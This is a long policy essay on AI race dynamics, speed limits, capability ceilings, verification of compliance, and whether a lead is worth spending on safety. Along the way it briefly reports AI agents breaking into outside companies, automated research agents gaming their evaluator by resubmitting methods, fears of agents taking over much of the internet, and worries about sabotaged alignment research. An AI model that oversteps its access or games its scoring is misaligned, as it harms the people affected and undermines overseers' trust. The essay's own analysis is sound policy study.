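Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose first that two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, except that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *m*. Both then choose a safety level of *m*/(2*e*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. (With *n* teams the level is *m*/(*ne*), so extra competitors add danger.) If the two teams can see both capabilities, the average gap between them is *m*/3, and the average safety level is *m*/(3*e*) when *m* is no greater than *e*. With *m* and *e* both at 1, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. This happens because a team that knows its rival is just behind has to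 keep cutting safety until the rival would no longer gain by overtaking it, while a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each cut.

This bears on proposals for openness between developers. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how good its models are, including an unreleased one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh that disadvantage. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model learn about capability but cannot make binding promises, so the result does not count against inspections that show whether a rival is keeping a limit. It does suggest that inspectors should report compliance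 without revealing how close the race is.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, each team chooses only once, luck determines capability, and a disaster is equally bad for all. The pressure to cut safety is weaker if second place is worth a good deal, or if developers can become more careful as they learn more.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to states. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make the race self-defeating. A state that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. A race also makes the winner more likely to lose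 control of what it builds. Even if the winner keeps control, its government would hold so much power that democracy at home might not survive. On this view, the two rivals are in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each would rather not build superintelligence if it could be sure that the other wasn't building it.

A supporter of racing can avoid this problem by giving up the first assumption. If AI gives a large advantage that grows gradually, the advantage may be worth competing for but not worth a war. Anthropic describes the contest with China in roughly this way. But a supporter who argues this can no longer claim that falling a few months behind would be final.

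### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that rivals might hold each other back without a signed agreement. They argue that a state close to AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage its project, and that this expectation can deter the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering with training runs, escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and end with bombing. In the first payoff table, this threat would remove the payoff of 10 that makes racing alone attractive.

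Deterrence of this sort works only if the rival notices the bid in time, can stop it without starting a larger war, and has made clear what it counts as a bid. Automated AI research makes all three harder. Outsiders can see little when a state improves its algorithms inside existing data centres, and fast progress leaves them less time to react. A government retaliates with nuclear weapons after an unmistakable event, but here it would have to attack based on its interpretation of a rival's research programme. If that interpretation is wrong, it may start the war it meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want inspections, partly assisted by AI, to reduce such mistakes, so even their alternative to an agreement would work better if the rivals had something close to an agreement.

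### Anthropic's plan and OpenAI's

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in this order, and Anthropic took the first without waiting for anyone else. For the United States, Amodei says, the third step means seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls in place.

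Of the five principles in Amodei's November outline for a federal law, only the speed limits against full recursive self-improvement and the principle on pacing would slow anyone down. The other three, on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, would mostly help outsiders find out what is happening. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and existing liability law to stay as strong as it is.

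The gap between Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law is evidence of what a shared rule could add. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so competition may not be the whole explanation. Still, a company that thought a longer wait was right but feared waiting alone would probably act this way.

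Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their main reason, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman added, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow.

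If every developer slows to the same speed, the leader stays ahead, but a shared ceiling on capability shrinks its lead because it arrives first and waits while the others catch up. A leader that stays at the ceiling for longer than its lead loses the lead entirely, even if nobody cheats. A government that cares most about staying ahead of China should therefore prefer a speed limit, while one that mostly fears losing control of AI has more reason to accept a ceiling.

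### Measuring the limit

Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested a number that could define such a ceiling. It is based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's scheme, in which each developer could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

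Loss has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects the large gains from better algorithms and data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to a statement by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered most of them.

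Developers would also have to account for the current pace of progress when setting the limits. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have needed more than four years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the latest model's value at the old rate, but would need under eight months at the new one.

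Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published the company's figures, but he doubts that loss can serve as the limit by itself. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

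Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

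Kaplan also expects that developers could game the measure, for instance by training an excellent model that predicts the chosen test text badly. Anthropic's other worry is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then leap ahead as soon as the limit rose. These objections are convincing against loss as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements.

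### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint safety document that does not limit how fast any company develops AI. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train frontier models: monitoring of the models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee in charge of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

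The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change anyone's best choice. The outside auditors could matter more than the promise, because a later agreement on speed would need someone in their role. The accord also leaves room for later laws.

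### Why companies cannot simply agree

American antitrust law makes it legally risky for rivals to agree to limit their speed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products closely resembles one. A good motive may not make the pact legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Sharing safety research or test methods is much easier to defend, because it does not restrict what anyone sells.

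Each company could instead adopt a published limit on its own, as Pachocki suggested. That is legally safer than a pact, although companies that visibly coordinate their separate promises may still look like parties to an agreement. Congress could grant an exemption, which Sacks opposes as a licence for a cartel. Critics of large companies also distrust the idea. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. A law that set the limit would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

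### A treaty to halt development

A national law would still not bind foreign rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt that could last decades.

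One draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. Because better algorithms would gradually make the permitted runs more dangerous, the treaty would also prohibit some research. Other countries would join to gain security and access to AI, or to avoid sanctions.

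Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, doing without some useful AI, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their proposal answers the competitiveness objection more completely than any other joint limit, but it would also require more of governments.

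### What outsiders could check

Rivals can more easily accept each of these limits if they can see whether the others are keeping it, and the parts of AI development they can see are the large ones.

| What the limit covers | How outsiders might check it | How easily a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large stocks of chips | Sales records, supply-chain tracking, inspections | With difficulty |
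| Data centres | Power use, intelligence work, site visits | With difficulty |
| Very large training runs | Monitoring of chips, inspectors on site | With difficulty, if the monitoring works |
| Waiting period for a new model | Usage logs, evaluators inside the company | Easily, unless evaluators have full access |
| Human approval of a run | Records, interviews with staff | Easily |
| Small experiments and new algorithms | Whistleblowers, interviews | Very easily |

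Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues would use this dependence to locate existing chips and track new ones. They would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At ordinary efficiency, 16 such chips would need several years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a few weeks to perform 10²², so the limit would still allow many small experiments. Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or only running an old one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first, until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can do some of the checking.

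Ideas are much harder to monitor than compute. A researcher, or an AI system, can discover a better training method with little compute, which then makes every permitted training run more powerful. As more progress comes from such methods, a limit on compute constrains less of it.

Another reason approval is hidden is that a chip works the same way whether a person or an AI system started the run. An executive's signature on a record doesn't prove that the executive understood the evidence. Outsiders could learn more by reading the documents the approver saw and questioning the staff who prepared them, but that requires having people inside the company.

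Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that those people might measure how much of the research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations verify these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Letting evaluators in has already produced results that would have been hard to obtain from outside. The Straits Times reports that in November the evaluation group METR, which Anthropic had let in the month before, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

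In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the company's employees will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and evaluators paid by the industry's own funders have a different conflict of interest. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. These are good reasons to pay evaluators from public money and give them legal powers. Amodei's November outline addresses part of the complaint because it would write embedded evaluators into law.

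Such access is much easier to imagine between American companies than between the United States and China, which would suspect each other's evaluators of spying. Governments may therefore have to rely mostly on monitoring chips and data centres. A cap on large training runs is relatively easy to check this way, but it slows everyone considerably. Requiring human approval may slow research far less, but compliance is easy to fake, so rivals who trust each other least may be able to agree only on the cap.

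### Whether a joint slowdown protects the leaders

Amodei's critics noticed that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his September essay within hours. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but "functions like a moat". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for a slower pace may be sincere but adds that slowing down would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others.

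The complaint has a real basis. A shared limit on the pace of development favors the leading companies because it preserves their lead. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Google. Leading companies could also earn more from their existing models if they no longer had to outspend each other on the next one.

Whether a limit favors the leading companies depends largely on whom it covers. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so under a law of the same form, a company training a weaker model would not have to wait and could use that time to catch up. A ceiling would also help followers for as long as the leaders had to wait at it. The complaint that limits favor the leaders is more persuasive against audits that apply to companies of every size, and against a pact whose terms the leading companies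 write themselves. Legislators could address the first problem by exempting developers well behind the frontier, and the second by setting the limits themselves and paying the people who check them.

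## The case that slower progress is worth some lost lead

Rivals may never agree on a joint limit, or may agree too late. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreements. A careful developer or country could still slow down alone. People who favor this admit that it would lose some of its lead. They want a limit largely because slower progress leaves more time to make AI safe before it becomes dangerous.

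### Spending a lead

A developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can put four months into safety work and still be two months ahead, which is called spending the lead.

How much safety work a lead allows depends on how fast the rival moves. Suppose the rival works at three times today's pace, and the leader would match that pace if it put everything into making AI more capable. By the catch-up formula, a lead equal to six months of work at today's pace lasts two months if the leader moves all its people and chips to safety work. It lasts six months if the leader moves a third of them and loses a third of its speed. Either way, the leader gets the equivalent of two months of full effort on safety.

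The gradual plan spreads this effort over three times as many calendar months. It probably does somewhat better in practice, because the last researchers and chips usually add less than the first ones did, so giving up a third of them should reduce speed by less than a third.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an earlier exchange in which Amodei listed examples, including the delay of the company's Mythos model and strict safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

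Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had complained, among other things, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may well keep giving up some of its lead, but it decides when, and nobody outside the company can rely on it doing so.

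### Why Amodei would slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because there was little to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had almost no examples of those dangers to study. Researchers now have plenty to study in today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

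After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that timeline is right, delaying such capabilities by a year would at least double the time left to prepare.

The same reasoning could justify waiting. Next year's models will be stronger and more instructive than this year's, so a developer might do better to save its lead for studying them. But nobody knows which model will be the last one that is safe to study, and a developer that waits too long may learn nothing in time.

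The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two is far too little time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the safety research. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, makes "buy time" the first principle of any plan. He wants AI research to progress steadily every year and avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that decades of progress might fit into a year or two. He expects domestic limits to reduce the American lead less than the objection assumes, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow with it.

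Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason for more time that has little to do with alignment. An intelligence explosion would force governments to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings, or who may use resources in space, much faster than their institutions were built to work. They would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Forethought thinks aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems but not all. If so, even a developer that had solved alignment would have some reason to go slower than it could.

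The limits adopted or proposed so far would delay AI progress by much less than any of these people want. Lifland's group modelled a 60 to 90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to an AI model. In the median case, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the takeoff, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. In the group's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The ranges around all these medians are wide. Still, a year's delay would require much stronger measures than those Anthropic has adopted or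 the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

### How much lead is worth losing

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if the leader rushes, 10 percent if it slows down and stays ahead, and 30 percent if a careless rival overtakes it. Suppose also that a leader that rushes is sure to stay ahead. As before, let *q* be the chance that slowing down gives the rival the lead. Slowing down is then safer as long as *q* is below (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 50 percent. If the chance of disaster when the rival overtakes is 60 percent instead of 30, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

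In reality, a leader that rushes might still lose. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of overtaking it even then, rushing carries a total risk of 22 percent, and slowing down is better until *q* reaches 60 percent. Slowing down can therefore raise the rival's chance by up to 40 points before it stops being the better choice, compared with 50 points in the first example.

Many people who raise the objection also fear that a rival could win without causing a disaster, with Chinese dominance as the result, and the calculation can include this. If *r* is the rival's risk of disaster and *w* is the harm of a disaster-free rival victory as a share of a disaster's harm, the expected harm if the rival wins is *r* + (1 − *r*)*w*. With *r* at 30 percent and *w* at 0.2, the expected harm is 44 percent of a disaster's, and the threshold drops from 50 to about 29 percent.

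| Harm of a rival's victory without disaster, as a share of a disaster | Highest acceptable *q* if the rival's risk is 30% | Highest acceptable *q* if the rival's risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 14% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |

The bottom row is for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster. Even that person should support a slowdown if it adds less than 11 percentage points to the chance of losing. To reject any slowdown at all, they would also have to believe, for example, that any delay is very likely to lose the lead, or that slowing down adds almost no safety.

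The result depends heavily on the second belief. If slowing down lowers the leader's risk only from 20 to 18 percent, the threshold in the top left cell falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, and the one at the bottom falls to about 2 percent.

Pessimists about alignment may see little benefit in a short delay, since they think the problem needs many years, but they also see less difference in risk between the rivals. If they put the chance of disaster at 60 percent in a rush, 55 percent after a short slowdown and 65 percent with the rival in front, the threshold is again 50 percent.

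### Whether time buys safety

All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much a month of delay lowers the risk of disaster. The best evidence about the current state of AI safety comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would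 detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions.

If the risk is low mainly because models' capabilities are limited, slower progress keeps it low for longer. This is a reason to slow down even if no research succeeds in the meantime. The protection is temporary, though. Once models are capable enough to be dangerous, people's safety will depend on the alignment work and safeguards of that time, and a delay that improved neither would only have postponed the danger.

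Developers could put the extra time to use. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, which means the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers for eleven months. Neither problem needs a scientific breakthrough to fix, but better tests and more careful checking take staff and time, which a company in a race is reluctant to spare.

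The tests matter particularly for limits on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, with much better access to the company's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. When a developer and its evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, a few months to improve the tests seem well worth having.

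### Calendar time, labor or stronger models

Some safety work now takes very little time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. It could not copy the behavior of a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the small model noticeably less capable.

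The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150.

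The comparison favored the agents, which could try again after each result while the researchers could not. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labor where people choose what to measure and refine the promising methods that agents find. Agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 monitored runs, such as by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

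For faults like these, the experiment weakens the case for a long delay. If agents can find a good method within days, a developer may not need to give up much of its lead to use it. The result also supports the argument that safety work needs stronger models, because the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models of 2023 could not have done this work. An earlier slowdown would have delayed these agents too.

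If a slowdown started now, however, developers would keep the assistants they already have. Its critics need to show that the next model would add more to safety research than to the danger. That may be true of some problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and nobody can study a tendency that has not appeared yet. But the argument for delay only requires that some useful work can be done in advance, and the more of it there is, the more a delay is worth.

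AI may also save time in theoretical research. Reed describes the plans of Resolution, a research organization that wants mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work with a great deal of AI. Models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Proof that an approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle would also be useful, because companies would know to abandon that approach, and the result could itself justify slowing down.

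Problems are harder when nobody can easily score the answer. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly for this reason, and they give supervising systems more capable than their supervisors as an example of a harder problem. On such problems, people have to read the work, argue about it and change their minds, and extra agents speed this up only a little. If most of the remaining risk lies there, extra calendar time would help safety research more than extra labor.

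### How developers could waste the time

Automated safety research may produce convincing work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if the AI researcher doesn't sabotage the work, the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, because many tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. The developer would then train its next model in the false belief that it knew how to align it. A year's delay spent this way could be worse than no delay, because the developer would become more confident without being any safer.

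This objection is strong against plans that use the time mainly to run more agents. It is much weaker against slowing down itself, because anyone who distrusts the agents' results should want people to have more time to check them. A developer that kept its speed would face the same errors with less time to find them.

Companies might not use the extra time for safety. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A company under that pressure could obey a waiting period and spend it preparing to go faster afterwards. A rule that only makes companies wait is therefore weaker than one that also moves staff and compute to safety work, as IFP proposes.

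Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) quotes Harlan Stewart, a critic of the AI companies, who objects that their leaders predict superhuman AI within years and also suggest that this leaves enough time to align it by trial and error. Trial and error works when people can survive an error and learn from it before the next attempt. Slower progress gives them more time to learn, but doesn't make the errors more survivable.

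### A jump when the limit ends

Chip production would continue during a pause on large training runs. If the compute available for training doubles every year, a two-year pause leaves four times as much at the end as at the beginning. Researchers would also have found better methods through small experiments. People who work on AI risk call this stock of unused compute and methods an overhang. The first developer to resume could skip several steps and train a model far more capable than any that people had studied, which would undo the benefit of gradual progress on which Amodei's argument depends.

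The size of the jump depends on the type of limit. The jump is most worrying after a long halt with a fixed end date. It matters less under pacing, because developers keep training and releasing models, only in smaller or later steps. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days holds back at most a few months of gains. Legislators could also raise a cap gradually instead of lifting it all at once. If one developer slows down and its rivals don't, the danger is that it loses its lead, since the rivals use the chips and hardly any overhang builds up in the industry as a whole.

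A conditional slowdown would avoid some of the problem. Developers could go at full speed until evidence showed that AI was about to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months, and then stretch that period to a few years. This would save the lead for when it is most useful. But this approach needs reliable measurements and a quick response, and METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggests that the measurements are not good enough yet.

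### What delay costs

Technology can also make the world safer, and slower progress delays those benefits. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* quotes a paper arguing that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. Vaccines protect against plagues, for instance, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The paper argues for managing the risks along the way rather than slowing down.

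The argument applies best to dangers that last as long as a stage of technology does. Suppose that every year with today's half-secured AI models carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack, and that better AI would end that danger. A two-year slowdown then adds about two points of risk. In the first example above, the leader's risk when it slows down rises from 10 to 12 percent, and the acceptable chance of losing the lead falls from 50 to 44 percent. The added risk matters, but it is modest if the main danger comes from carelessly training a much more capable model. The paper's claim is also about technology in general over the long run, and may not hold for the few years in which AI overtakes people.

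The lives lost to slower progress are easier to picture. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. A slowdown that cut the risk by ten points, as in the example, would be worth many years of waiting by this measure, even without counting future generations. A slowdown that didn't reduce the risk would still lead to 20 million more deaths for each year of delay.

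The estimate is probably too high for the limits under discussion. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and new drugs need trials in people however quickly AI designs them. If a waiting period did delay every medical benefit by five months, the top of Lifland's range for white-collar work, about 8 million more people would die. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would still offset those deaths.

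## How much speed human approval costs

How long a lead lasts under a limit depends on the competitive penalty, which is how much the limit slows research. For human approval, the same simple arithmetic can give a penalty of 1 percent or 80 percent, depending on how often people have to approve something, how long they take, and how fast the research would go without them.

### A reviewer who never speeds up

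Suppose human review takes up 5 percent of today's research cycle, and AI makes the other 95 percent ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle then runs about 6.9 times faster (1 / (0.05 + 0.95/10)). If AI makes the other work a hundred times faster, the whole cycle runs only about 16.8 times faster. A rival that also hands the review to AI gets the full tenfold or hundredfold gain. A developer that keeps its human reviewers is therefore about 31 percent slower than that rival in the first case and 83 percent slower in the second.

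In general, if review takes a share *h* of today's cycle and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the penalty is

*h*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *h*(*k* − 1)).

| Human review as a share of today's cycle | Penalty if all else is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Within each row, review takes the same amount of time in every column, and its share of the cycle grows only because the other work gets faster. An approval rule that slows a developer only slightly when a legislature passes it could therefore take away most of the developer's speed a few years later. If review takes 5 percent of today's cycle and the rest of the work becomes ten times faster, the developer makes 6.9 months of progress at today's pace every month, while an unrestricted rival makes 10. The rival gains about 3.1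 months of progress on the developer each month, so it would erase a lead worth six months of progress at today's pace in less than two months.

This calculation assumes that no part of the rival's cycle needs people. Suppose another 5 percent of the cycle needs people at both companies, perhaps to repair machines or settle budgets. The rival is then also limited to 16.8 times today's speed, even if everything else goes a hundred times faster, and the penalty for human review falls from 83 to about 45 percent.

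Bottlenecks of that kind may not last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, and assumes that the share only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Tasks that the law reserves for people, such as approval, don't shrink in this way. Approval would therefore slow research little while people still did much of the other work, but could become the main limit on its speed once they did not. Supporters of a speed limit would see this as the purpose of the rule, because it would slow research most when research is fastest.

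### How fast AI research is moving

Whether the bottleneck argument already applies depends on *k*, and developers' employees give high figures for it. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about 4x from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview and about 2x from its own research, but warns about both figures. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff were informally reporting about 12x by November.

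These numbers are weak evidence of how much faster the models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the company's survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't correspond clearly to any particular kind of speed-up. METR criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that in earlier research people answered such questions inaccurately. Even an accurate answer about programming may not show much about research as a whole. In a simple case from the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, half of the work is something other than coding and no amount of code can replace it, so infinitely fast coding at most doubles the output.

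Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reporting. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed the tools made them faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown itself no longer matters much, but the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed still does.

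Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* suggest a real speedup, but by then the method had become unreliable. Many developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI, and METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that their absence probably makes the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast programmers finish tasks, which is one part of building a better model.

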